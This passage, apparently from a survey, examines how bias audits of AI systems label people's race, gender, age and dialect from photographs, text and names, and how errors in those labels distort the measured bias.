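The majority of players guessed the sex of 84% of the users correctly. Individual players who made at least seven guesses were right 71% of the time on average, so a vote among three annotators would probably be right between 71% and 84% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues took the correct answers from other annotators rather than from self-reports. Those annotators had looked at each user's profile and any Facebook or LinkedIn pages they could find.

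The crowd mistook 16 men for women and 16 women for men, so its totals were still correct, with 98 people in the male group. An auditor who checked only the totals would miss that about one person in six was in the wrong group.

Most of these mistakes were probably not careless, since a program that Nguyen and colleagues trained on other users' tweets also got 21 of those 32 people wrong. One 16-year-old boy talked mostly with female friends and used a lot of hearts, and 77% of players took him for a girl. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people express gender in their writing to different degrees and in different ways, so more annotators or better software may not help much.

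Players' guesses of users' ages were off by 4.8 years on average. They tended to guess too high for the youngest users and too low for those in their late twenties or older, and the error grew with age. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people of working age feel the most pressure to write in standard language, which makes a 35-year-old hard to tell from a 50-year-old. Only 32 of the 200 users were 40 or older, so the average error would probably be larger in a collection with a greater share of older writers.

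Because text reveals so little about its writer's demographics, researchers often label the writer's photograph instead. *Gender Inference using Statistical Name Characteristics in Twitter* (2016) uses a dataset that began with 50,000 random Twitter users. Three crowd workers judged each user's gender from the profile picture, and a user got a label, which the paper calls "ground truth", only if all three agreed. About a quarter of the users (12,681) got one.

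For *Arap-Tweet* (2018), a collection of tweets in Arabic dialects, annotators guessed users' ages from their profile photographs and then consulted How-Old.net, a Microsoft website that estimates age from a face. If they couldn't determine a user's gender or age, they replaced that user with another. Audits that use such collections inherit the problems of labelling faces, even though the collections contain only text. The collections also leave out people whose profile pictures don't show their faces.

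### Inferring dialect from location

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, used location to find tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary. Earlier researchers had searched for keywords, which finds only expressions that someone has thought to search for. Blodgett and colleagues took 59.2 million American tweets from 2013 that included coordinates and matched each one to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. For each of the 2.8 million users, they averaged the shares of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents over all the places the person had tweeted from.

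A statistical model then sorted every word of every tweet into one of four vocabularies, one for each group. The probability that a word belongs to vocabulary *k* is proportional to

(frequency of the word in *k*) × (n_k + 10 × s_k) / (n + 10)

Here n is the number of other words in the tweet, n_k is how many of them are currently in vocabulary *k*, and s_k is the average share of group *k* in the places the user tweeted from. Those places count as much as ten words of the tweet. For a ten-word tweet by someone whose locations average 60% Black residents, the second factor is (9 + 6) / 19, or 0.79, if the other nine words are all in the African American vocabulary, and 6 / 19, or 0.32, if none of them are, so a tweet's wording can outweigh the user's locations. The program repeated the sorting 300 times, updating the vocabularies as it went.

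Finally, Blodgett and colleagues kept users who drew at least 80% of their words from the African American vocabulary, which gave them 830,000 tweets. They have good evidence that these tweets contain the dialect. The spelling "sholl" for "sure" was about 1,800 times as likely in this vocabulary as in the others. Constructions such as "I be tripping" were 12 times as common as in a matching collection from users of the White vocabulary.

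The tweets are much weaker evidence of a user's race. Everyone who tweets only from the same block group starts with the same census percentages, whatever their own race, and Blodgett and colleagues call these figures "a rough proxy" for a user's demographics. Many African Americans do not speak African American English, and some people of other races do. The 80% rule also leaves out Black users who tweet mostly in standard English.

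The vocabularies' names can also mislead. The "Asian" vocabulary included Spanish and other foreign words, and people's use of it had a correlation of only 0.29 with the share of Asian residents where they tweeted. The corresponding correlations for the other three vocabularies were at least 0.83.

A filter's error rates can differ much more between dialects than between races. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 20% of tweets in African American English and 10% of other tweets, regardless of who wrote them. If Black users write 30% of their tweets in the dialect and White users write 2%, the filter will wrongly remove 13% of Black users' tweets and 10.2% of White users' tweets. The gap is 10 points between dialects but only 2.8 points between races. An auditor who reported the 10-point gap as racial bias would exaggerate the effect on Black users as a whole, though the 2.8-point gap understates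 the effect on Black users who write almost entirely in the dialect.

### What does a name signal?

Audits of language models often use names to signal race and gender. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) traces the method to labour economics, where researchers sent employers CVs that differed only in the name and found that those with White-sounding names got more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. It also cites an audit of more than 750,000 prompts about hiring and pay, in which language models' recommendations favoured White women's names.

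The method depends on people associating the names with the intended group. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 such experiments on racial discrimination by people, and fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. He therefore asked 7,881 American crowd workers which race or ethnicity, if any, they associated with names from New York birth records, which also listed the mothers' race and education.

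DaQuan and Jabari show why the mothers' education matters. About 92% of the children with either name had Black mothers. But only 13% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had been to college, compared with 57% of those who chose Jabari. These are the percentages of answers in which workers recognised a Black name as Black:

| Education of the mothers who use the name | Recognised as Black |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of names | 91.8 |
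| Middle half | 76.8 |
| Highest quarter | 59.5 |

Surnames also affected recognition. Workers recognised Black first names 82.5% of the time with a surname such as Washington, 75.0% with no surname, and 66.5% with a surname such as Becker.

An auditor who wants a clear signal of race will therefore tend to choose names that less educated mothers use. Five studies in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) found that such names convey class as well as race. If a model recommends a lower salary for DaQuan than for Jake, it could be responding to race or class. Comparing Jabari with Jake reduces the difference in class, but fewer people will recognise Jabari as a Black name. Distinctive names are also fairly unusual. Only 18.9% of Black children born in New York from 1994 to 2012 had a name more common among the children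 of Black mothers than those of White mothers.

### Whom do name-based tools misclassify?

Researchers and companies also use names to label real people, usually with software that looks up how common a name is in each group. If 77% of the people called Leslie in its records are women, the software typically labels every Leslie a woman and is wrong about the other 23%.

In *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023) compared several of these tools with the self-reports of 19,924 people who had written social science articles. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, misgendered only 4.6% of them overall, but its error rate was 3.5 times as high for women as for men. It misgendered every non-binary person because its only labels are male and female. It also misgendered 43% of Chinese women, compared with 13% of Chinese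 men.

Chinese names lose information when people write them in the Latin alphabet. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, that both become "Wei Zhang" in an English database. Software could not distinguish them by the Latin spelling alone, however much data it had.

Errors were even more uneven for race. The best tool misclassified 14% of authors overall, but its error rate was over 50% for Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern and North African authors, and under 10% for White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese authors. Many Black and White Americans have the same names, partly because of the history of slavery, and the tool tends to label people with shared names White. Parents' education also affected the error rates, but in opposite directions for Black and Indian authors, so the same correction would not work for both.

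Auditors could try to avoid errors by leaving out names that the software labels with low confidence. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, found that this made the remaining labels more accurate but excluded a disproportionate number of people from Asian countries.

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* that researchers should never use names to infer real people's identities. Error rates from one population do not carry over to another. For example, "Andrea" is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. The only way to know how often the labels are wrong is therefore to ask the people concerned. Errors are also harmful, and they mostly affect people whom researchers already tend to overlook, such as trans people and people with names from outside Europe. Parents choose most names, so a name is better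 evidence about the parents than about the person who has it.

The main counterargument is that some inequalities would go unmeasured without inferred labels. Gautam and colleagues cite Mohammad, who inferred gender from names to study academic publishing. He acknowledged that this would misgender some people, but weighed that against the benefits of finding disparities. Lockhart's results weaken this defence, because errors that differ so much between groups can create a disparity or hide one. Lockhart and Gautam's team both still accept using names to study how other people perceive someone, for example whether journal editors treat authors with East Asian names differently. The editors see the same name the researcher does, so it doesn't matter whether the author identifies as East Asian.

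Audits that give a language model an invented user called Tyrone avoid most of these objections, because there is no real person to mislabel. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what models associate with names. They consider it only "marginally acceptable" to draw conclusions about gender bias from invented people who are all supposed to be women, because this reinforces the idea that names reveal gender.

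### Does the choice of cue change the measured bias?

An auditor can use a name, a dialect or a plain statement to signal that a user is Black. If these cues were interchangeable, audits using any of them would find roughly the same bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts. They asked three language models for medical, salary and legal advice that should not depend on the user's race or gender, such as whether to see a doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a single number for a salary.

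Tonneau and colleagues signalled the user's race in four ways. The first two added a note to the model's memory, giving either the user's first name or their race. The third placed an earlier conversation with a real Black or White user before the question. The fourth rewrote the question in African American English, so that "I have had" became "I done had".

The cues often gave contradictory results. Three models and three kinds of advice made nine comparisons between Black and White users. In eight of them, at least one cue led to higher salaries or more "yes" answers for Black users while another led to the opposite, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The same was true of eight of the nine comparisons between men and women. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily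 right, though, because the results for dialect differed from it most often but could still be a good guide to how models treat people who write that way.

Tonneau and colleagues found that the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled. They measured how much each cue changed a model's answer to each question. The changes had a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same, but 0.66 between different types of cue for the same group.

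One reason is that models often don't recognise the cue. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often two of them answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user, in percent:

| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| African American English | 14.5 | 9.7 |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2 | 8.6–35.6 |
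| Earlier conversation | Under 2 | Under 2 |

If a model gives users named Tyrone and Jake similar answers, it may be treating Black and White users equally, or it may not have connected the names with race. The salary GPT-5.2 suggested changed by about $1,239 depending on the race it inferred. It changed by $238 depending on the race the cue was meant to signal, an effect that could be due to chance.

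Cues also change other features of a prompt. The third model, OLMo2-7B, never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, but the dialect changed its answers more than the other two models' answers. It may have been responding to informal grammar or shorter, simpler sentences, but a model's answer to a direct question about race doesn't necessarily show what influenced its advice. Tonneau and colleagues compared the dialect with standard English rather than with another informal dialect, so their result combines the effects of race, grammar and formality.

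Other recent studies also find that the cue matters, but they disagree about whether models show more bias when the prompt states a person's group or only implies it. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), most models made more biased decisions when the prompt stated people's demographic group than when it gave their names. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) likewise found more bias when the prompt described someone as a dialect speaker than when the person wrote in dialect. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues with the opposite result. Models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt mentioned race, but associated African American English with negative traits.

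In Haq and Saldías's experiment, the kind of problem an auditor would find depended on how the prompt signaled race. Two open models refused more requests when users said they were Black. They refused almost no requests written in African American English, but their answers to these were more negative on sensitive topics. The dialect prompt, which began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", was also much more casual than the standard one, so tone may explain some of the difference.

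Most people don't tell a chatbot their race before asking for help, so tests that state a person's demographic identity may be a poor guide to everyday use. Names are more realistic in some settings, such as job applications, but deleting them doesn't remove every cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of CVs still revealed demographic identity after the researchers removed identifying details.

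## What do the labels measure: identity, appearance or treatment?

An auditor who reports that a model "does worse on Black people" could mean people who identify as Black, people whom strangers see as Black, or people with dark skin. A perceived label can measure one of these well and another poorly. Social scientists have a standard method, measurement modelling, for working out which one a label measures well. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that AI bias researchers should use it too.

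### Measurement modelling

Researchers often want to measure a construct, which is something they can't observe, such as a person's socioeconomic status. They infer it from something they can observe, such as income. Their assumption about how the two are related is called the measurement model. The simplest model treats income as equal to status, which assigns too low a status to a wealthy artist with a low income.

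Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as that the errors are no larger in one group than in another. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where women and men both overstate their height but men overstate it more, so the heights reported there would exaggerate the difference between men and women.

A wrong assumption about what data measure can do harm even when the data are accurate. Some US healthcare providers used software to pick patients for extra care, and the software treated patients' past costs as a measure of their needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their treatment cost less than that of equally sick White patients, and even accurate cost records would have understated their needs. Only 18% of the patients picked by one such model were Black.

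For a perceived race label, the construct might be racial identity, and the observations are three annotators' answers. Auditors usually adopt a measurement model in which the majority answer equals the person's race, though they seldom write this assumption down. It could be false even if the annotators report exactly what they see.

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and treat each as a matter of degree:

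| Validity | What it asks | Applied to a perceived race label |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Usually, but anyone checking them against the photographs is judging by appearance, just as the annotators did |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant to the construct, and nothing else? | A photograph shows appearance, but little of a person's ancestry, culture or self-description |
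| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct that researchers have already validated? | It matches self-reports well for most Black and White people, and poorly for some other groups |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | Not entirely, since a janitor's uniform makes observers more likely to see a face as Black |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that were not used to make it? | If it captures how strangers see people, it should help predict whom the police stop |
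| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded theories about the construct? | If employers discriminate by appearance, it should help explain who gets job interviews |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | It can expose discrimination, but it can also make racial categories look like facts of nature |

Convergent validity is easy to overestimate. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two tools for predicting crime will tend to agree if both count arrests as crimes, but this agreement isn't evidence about crimes that never led to an arrest. Likewise, two face datasets could agree on every label just because both sets of annotators judged by appearance, though Khan and Fu found that in practice datasets often disagree.

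Other researchers now use this framework beyond demographic labels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies it to language models that grade text. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, says construct validity still receives limited attention in AI evaluation.

### One person, several races

Roth (2016), in *The multiple dimensions of race*, separates six things that researchers call "race". One of her examples is Salvador, a restaurant worker in New York, whose case Smith, Martinez and colleagues, in *Beyond the Boxes, Part 3*, quote in their advice to health researchers:

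| Dimension | What it means | Salvador |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | How people describe their own race, without fixed options | Puerto Rican |
| Self-classification | The box they tick on a form | White |
| Observed race | The race others assign to them | Black, according to some Americans |
| Reflected race | The race they believe others assign to them | Hispanic |
| Phenotype | Their physical features | Dark skin, Indigenous features |
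| Ancestry | Where their forebears came from | Mixed |

Salvador gives different answers about his race, and none of them is a mistake. He ticks "White" on the census because no option fits, and because people in Puerto Rico let him consider himself closer to White than to Black. He thinks Americans see him as Hispanic because of his accent and name, neither of which would show in a photograph.

FairFace's annotators would probably have labelled Salvador Black or Latino. Neither label matches his census form, but either could match how passers-by in New York see him.

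The Society Pages' *Creating a Latino Race* describes Blanca, an arts administrator in Puerto Rico who looks European but identifies as Puerto Rican because of her mixed roots. Annotators would probably label her White, so an audit would compare her against people who describe themselves the same way but aren't labeled White.

Gender has similar dimensions. Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, distinguishes sex, which depends on anatomy, chromosomes and hormones, from gender, which Western culture has traditionally treated as following from sex. Gender includes identity (how people understand themselves) and presentation (how they dress, move and speak). Suppose a doctor recorded Robin as female at birth, Robin identifies as non-binary, and Robin has short hair and wears men's suits. Annotators would probably answer "male". That is a reasonable label for Robin's presentation, which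 is what MIAP's annotators had to judge. FairFace doesn't specify which dimension its "male" label refers to.

Asking annotators for someone's sex wouldn't necessarily avoid this problem. Keyes cites research in which people judge one another's gender from posture, clothes and voice, and only afterwards justify the judgement by pointing to the body. Annotators might therefore believe they are reporting sex when they are mostly reporting presentation.

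### The case against labels from photographs

Critics of perceived labels make an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Bias audits make claims about racial or gender groups.
2. Nobody can see in a photograph whether a person belongs to one of these groups.
3. Labels that annotators assign from photographs therefore misdescribe the groups, and so do the audits.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because people can often infer what they can't see. In Feliciano's study, students' labels matched the self-descriptions of more than nine in ten daters who identified as only Black or only White. The match is much worse for other people, but that supports the critics' argument only for those people. Critics could also argue that race and gender aren't the kind of fact a photograph records, however accurate the guesses are. Keyes argues this about gender and several other scholars argue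 it about race, though their reasons differ.

Keyes holds that a person's body doesn't determine their gender. Keyes read 58 papers on automatic gender recognition, published between 1995 and 2017, and found that 94.8% treated gender as having two categories, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as based on physical features. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a face tagged as female was "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

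Accuracy figures can hide this problem. Keyes describes a study that compared software's gender labels with Twitter biographies containing words such as "husband" or "mom". The labels matched the biographies for 82% of the women and 86% of the men. But the researchers sorted every biography into male or female, so their test could not detect errors about non-binary people. Keyes also rejects the defence that trans people are few and all software makes some mistakes, because the error rate is itself a form of discrimination if the mistakes fall mainly on one group.

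In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2018) argue that race is a status that societies ascribe to people, using their bodies, class, supposed ancestry and state policies. The rules for assigning it can change quickly. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, ruling that he was not Caucasian. In 1923 it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, who was from India, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. Benthall and Haynes conclude that racial statistics don't reflect a stable "ground truth".

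This is a serious objection to treating a majority vote as someone's true race, but it also weakens the case for treating self-reports as the truth. If other people assign race, then annotators who look at a face and answer "Black" are doing a small, artificial version of what officials, neighbours and employers do, rather than guessing at something hidden inside the person. The critics' argument that photographs misdescribe the group is therefore stronger for gender identity than for race.

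Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that race is a relation between people and institutions, but researchers treat it as a fixed attribute, like height, with a handful of interchangeable values. This hides the groups' unequal power and makes it easy to forget that somebody assigned the values.

Hanna and colleagues' best example is COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones, and hundreds of papers have since discussed the finding. The defendants' races came from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. When Hanna and colleagues asked Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, how the office had classified people, he didn't know. Police records can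 draw on self-reports, other official records or an officer's impression, so researchers using the data didn't know which dimension of race they were comparing.

### When perception is the right thing to measure

Defenders of perceived labels can reject the assumption that audits are about identity. A security guard might follow Salvador around a shop because he looks Black, even though he marked "White" on his census form. An audit of shop-security software that used his census answer would count him among the White customers and could miss the problem, so his self-report is the wrong measure for this purpose.

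Following Roth, Hanna and colleagues accept that observed race is suitable for studying discrimination, residential segregation and criminal justice, and racial identity for studying voting, social networks and political mobilisation. They say observed race and physical appearance are practically the same for a computer vision system, because appearance is all it has to use. They object to calling the result "race" without qualification.

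Jacobs and Wallach are less willing to accept inferred labels and prefer self-reports. They consider inferring race or gender "fraught", even after careful checks of reliability and validity, because it is likely to cause harm. Showing that perception is the right construct answers the objection that inferred labels are inaccurate, but it doesn't address the risk of harm.

Another problem with this defence is that discrimination depends on what a particular employer, police officer or model perceives, and annotators may perceive something else. *Elective Race* (Rich, 2013) describes a lawsuit by a man named Longmire, who alleged that his employer underpaid him once he disclosed that he had White and African-American ancestry. If he was right, the employer acted on what Longmire had said, which a photograph may not show. Even if annotators unanimously labelled him White, that label would put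 him in the wrong group for studying the discrimination he alleged.

Hanna and colleagues distinguish between observed race judged from appearance alone and observed race judged after some interaction. The first suits research on racial profiling and on discrimination in public places. They recommend the second for research on workplaces and housing, since employers and landlords often learn a person's surname and hear an accent. Crowd workers who see a cropped face judge from appearance alone, as a passer-by would, so their labels are a better guide to how people are treated on the street than in a job interview.

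Perceptions of race also vary between countries. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of Australia, where "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. South Africans class many people of mixed African ancestry as "coloured", whereas Americans would usually see them as Black. In Latin America, people may classify two individuals with similar skin tones differently because of their hair texture and facial features. If an auditor hires American annotators to test a recruitment tool for Brazil, the labels will reflect American perceptions of race rather than Brazilian ones.

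A model may differ from annotators more than any employer does, because it could respond to hair, lighting or image quality without grouping faces by race the way people do. If it gives worse answers for faces that annotators label Black, the gap between the two sets of photographs is real, but the labels alone don't show that the model was reacting to perceived race. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar problem with names that people meant as signals of race but that models often did not connect with race.

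The defence is strongest when annotators resemble the people whose judgement matters and see the same evidence. A test of whether passers-by would treat two people differently nearly meets these conditions, but an audit of pay decisions that uses labels from cropped faces does not.

### What harm can a label do?

Most of the harms Keyes describes come from software in everyday use. Engineers have proposed gender recognition for toilets and changing rooms, where it would alert an operator if someone of the "wrong" gender walked in. If the classifier misgendered a trans woman, she could face questioning, expulsion or the police. In another proposal, a billboard would advertise cars to men and dresses to women, so a trans man might see it switch to dresses as he approached. Keyes cites research linking misgendering to lower self-esteem and feeling more stigmatised.

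A wrong label in an audit's spreadsheet is usually less harmful, since the person in the picture will probably never see it. But other researchers may train classifiers on the labels, and a company may then install one of those classifiers where people do notice it. Labels can also cause a less visible harm that Keyes calls erasure. When a dataset offers only "male" and "female", an auditor can't find out that a model fails non-binary people, and readers of the audit may wrongly conclude that the model treats everyone equally.

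Racial labels can also make social categories look natural. The US government's standard describes its racial categories as a "social–political construct" with no scientific basis, yet the National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) warns that using them in research encourages people to give them biological meaning. Hanna and colleagues note that medical researchers who treat race as a natural category can overlook the environmental and social causes of unequal health. An audit could invite a similar mistake. "The model fails on Southeast Asian faces" sounds like a fact about a type of face, when the explanation might be that the training data included few photographs from Southeast Asia.

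Switching to physical measurements doesn't remove the risk. Hanna and colleagues support skin-tone comparisons like those in Gender Shades, but they are wary of IBM's Diversity in Faces, a dataset that labels the dimensions and proportions of people's faces. Pseudoscientists once used such measurements to rank races and judge people's character, and Hanna and colleagues worry that somebody will train models to judge character the same way.

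Refusing to label anyone also causes problems. Benthall and Haynes argue that auditors who ignore racial categories leave inequality unmeasured, but that using the categories helps to entrench them. *Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, summarises the resulting dispute over whether companies should infer race to find discrimination. Sceptics doubt the inferences and the categories, and also worry that companies may use the data to adjust an algorithm when more radical change is needed.

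### Keep, refine or replace the categories?

Researchers mostly haven't explained their racial categories, which makes the categories hard to defend. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that discussed race at a leading algorithmic fairness conference between 2018 and 2020. Only 24 used specific racial categories, and they used 14 different schemes. The most common, in 11 papers, was some version of Black and White. No paper used the exact categories of the US census.

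Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their choice of racial categories. Some reasons were practical, such as that the data came that way or that an algorithm could handle only two groups. Three papers disclosed how they handled multiracial people: one had a "mixed" category, one put them under "other", and one left them out. Abdu and colleagues point out that leaving such choices unreported gives researchers a lot of freedom. An auditor could try all three options and report the one with the smallest gap, and readers couldn't tell.

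Abdu and colleagues want researchers to justify the categories they choose. They don't conclude that everyone should use the same ones, because different questions can call for different groups. About 7% of the papers treated race as a matter of personal identity, while 45% described it in terms of legal protection. So most of these researchers weren't claiming to study identity, though few were clear about what they were studying instead.

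Mickel wants to refine the categories and document them better. The US government counts people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, although many don't see themselves that way. An auditor who follows this rule can't tell whether a model works poorly for them. A single "Latino" category similarly hides differences between darker- and lighter-skinned Latinos. Mickel proposes a form, CIRCSheets, on which dataset creators record who decided each person's race, how people who fit several categories were classified, and what the annotators' cultural backgrounds were.

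To show that these choices matter, Mickel trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending from different selections of the COMPAS data. In one version, "non-White" meant only Hispanic defendants, and in another it also included those recorded as "Other". Overall accuracy stayed between 67.4% and 68.0%, but the share of Hispanic defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend ranged from 15.8% to 22.8%.

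That range may reflect a difference of only four people, since the percentages are consistent with a test set containing just 57 Hispanic defendants who did not reoffend. The experiment also changed which defendants each classifier learned from, whereas an auditor who redraws the categories only regroups the results. It is therefore suggestive evidence about training data but offers little about audit labels.

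Mickel's attempt to fill in the form for COMPAS is more persuasive. Mickel could list the racial categories but could not say who had assigned them, on what basis, or how they had classified multiracial defendants. Documentation therefore helps only if someone records these details when the labels are made.

Benthall and Haynes propose replacing racial categories for some purposes. Software would detect patterns of segregation in where people live and whom they know, and form groups from those patterns. A developer could use these groups to make a system fairer without recording anyone as Black or White.

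Hanna and colleagues share their diagnosis but reject this remedy. Race would still affect how people treat one another even if it were removed from the data. Groups that make sense for housing may make little sense for policing or schools. People would probably interpret the new groups as races anyway, as customers of genetic ancestry tests do with their results, despite geneticists' warnings. A simpler obstacle for audits of photographs is that scraped pictures of strangers don't come with addresses or lists of friends.

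Governments are still changing the categories too. According to UCLA's *Latino is Not a Race* (2024), US federal agencies will now ask about race and ethnicity in a single question that lists "Latino/Hispanic" as a racial category. Since 1977 they had recorded it separately, as an ethnic origin. Some Latino groups recommended the change, but others, particularly those representing Afro-Latinos, opposed it because they fear that the Census Bureau will count someone who ticks both "Latino" and "Black" as multiracial, and no longer as a Latino person who is Black.

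FairFace treats Latino as a race, which is contestable. This choice now matches the official American format, but annotators are no better at recognising Latino people than before.

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article about variables that stand in for race, such as postcodes, argues that no technical method can settle these questions. Judges used to decide when a variable was racial enough to matter in law, but now the people who build algorithms often decide, using their own intuitions. The article considers this a political choice. An auditor also makes a political choice when deciding that a dataset has seven races, or that Salvador belongs to one of them.

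For audits of photographs, refining the categories seems more promising than replacing them, since it needs no data that the auditor lacks. But a better list of races won't help an auditor who needed a different dimension altogether. Hanna and colleagues adapted Roth's work into a guide that pairs each dimension of race with the outcomes it suits. Extending the idea to gender, age and AI systems gives roughly these matches:

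| What the audit asks | Suitable label | How another label could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does a face detector miss people with darker skin? | Skin tone | People of one race can have very different skin tones |
| Does a model treat people differently because of how they look in a photograph? | Perceived race, gender presentation or apparent age, judged from the same photograph | Self-reports may not match what the photograph shows |
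| Does a hiring tool repeat employers' discrimination? | Race as employers would perceive it, including from names and accents | Annotators who see only a face miss the other cues |
| Does a service work equally well for people who identify with different groups? | Self-reported race and gender | Perceived labels put some people in groups they don't identify with |
| Does a system misgender people? | Self-reported gender or pronouns | Annotators may make the same mistakes as the system |
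| Does a health model reflect known disease rates? | Self-classification, with the same categories as the health statistics | Different categories make the figures hard to compare |
| Does a medical tool suit different bodies? | The relevant physical trait, such as anatomy or hormone levels | Neither identity nor presentation reliably indicates it |
| Do people feel that a system treats them differently because of race? | The race they think others see | Their own identity may differ from it |
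| Does an age check let children through? | Date of birth | Some children look like adults |

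## How do label errors change the bias an audit reports?

Even the right kind of label will be wrong for some people. A person's true group is the one they report if the audit is about identity, or the one most strangers would choose if it is about appearance. The effect of wrong labels on the reported bias depends on how common they are and on whether annotators tend to mislabel the same people the model gets wrong.

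### Why unrelated errors make a gap look smaller

Suppose a face detector misses 20% of the people in group A and 10% of those in group B, a true gap of 10 percentage points. Let *a* be the share of people labelled A who truly belong to A, and *b* the share of people labelled B who truly belong to B. Assume also that, within each true group, the detector misses mislabelled people as often as correctly labelled ones. Each measured rate is then a mixture of the two true rates:

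measured rate for A = *a* × (true rate for A) + (1 − *a*) × (true rate for B)

measured rate for B = *b* × (true rate for B) + (1 − *b*) × (true rate for A)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

If *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0.95, the auditor finds miss rates of 17% and 10.5%, and reports a gap of 6.5 points instead of the true 10. Errors of this kind make a model look fairer than it is. They reverse the gap only if *a* + *b* is below 1, which means the labels are worse than random.

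The reported gap can shrink a lot for groups that annotators often mislabel. Of the veterans whom hospital staff recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, only 48% identified that way. If the rest were White, and nearly all the White labels were right, an audit comparing the two groups would report slightly less than half of the true gap.

The measured gap depends on the sizes of the groups as well as the annotators' accuracy. If annotators correctly label 90% of the people in group A and 95% of those in group B, the measured gap is 85% of the true gap when the groups are the same size. It falls to 48% of the true gap when only 5% of the people belong to A, because the people in B mislabeled as A then outnumber the people in A who are labeled correctly.

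With three or more groups, unrelated errors can also create a gap between two groups that the model treats equally. For example, a detector might miss 10% of White and Latino people and 20% of Southeast Asian people. If a fifth of the people labelled Latino are really Southeast Asian, the measured miss rate for Latino people is 12%, and the auditor will report a gap between Latino and White people that doesn't exist.

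### When annotators and models fail on the same pictures

The formula fails when labelling error is related to the outcome the audit measures, which is called differential error. This is probably common in photographs, since blurred, dark and partly hidden figures are hard both for annotators to label and for detectors to find.

In an example with 100 women and 100 men, the detector misses 10 of the men. It also misses 8 of the 80 women who are clearly visible and 8 of the 20 who are blurred. It therefore misses 16% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap of 6 percentage points.

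Suppose the annotators mistake all 20 blurred women for men. The detector missed 8 of the 80 people labelled as women (10%) and 18 of the 120 labelled as men (15%). The auditor will report a 5-point gap in the wrong direction, and may conclude that the detector is worse for men. If the annotators had instead mislabelled 20 women at random, the measured gap would have been about 5 points in the right direction.

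Real annotators would label some blurred women correctly, but they might well mistake blurred women for men more often than the reverse. In the research on judging sex from hands, people leaned towards "male" when they had less visual information.

Differential error can also exaggerate a gap. The best-studied case comes from American lending. Companies generally may not ask people applying for credit cards or car loans about their race, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. They used these estimates to support a $98 million settlement with a car lender. Researchers later found that this method tended to overstate racial gaps.

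In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use an example to show how label errors can change the bias an audit reports. Two neighbourhoods each have 100 loan applicants. In the richer one, 70 applicants belong to an advantaged group and 30 to a disadvantaged group. In the poorer one, 30 belong to the advantaged group and 70 to the disadvantaged group. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 percentage points.

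Suppose a lender approves everyone in one neighbourhood and no one in another, and the true gap in approval rates between two racial groups is 40 points. An auditor who doesn't know anyone's race might label all applicants with the majority race of their neighbourhood. If 30% of those labels are wrong, the measured gap grows to 100 points, because the neighbourhood determines both the label and the loan. Errors at the same rate but unrelated to the loan decision would have reduced the gap to 16 points.

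Clothes can distort an audit of photographs in the same way if they influence both the race annotators perceive and the income a model predicts.

### What happens when auditors drop unclear cases?

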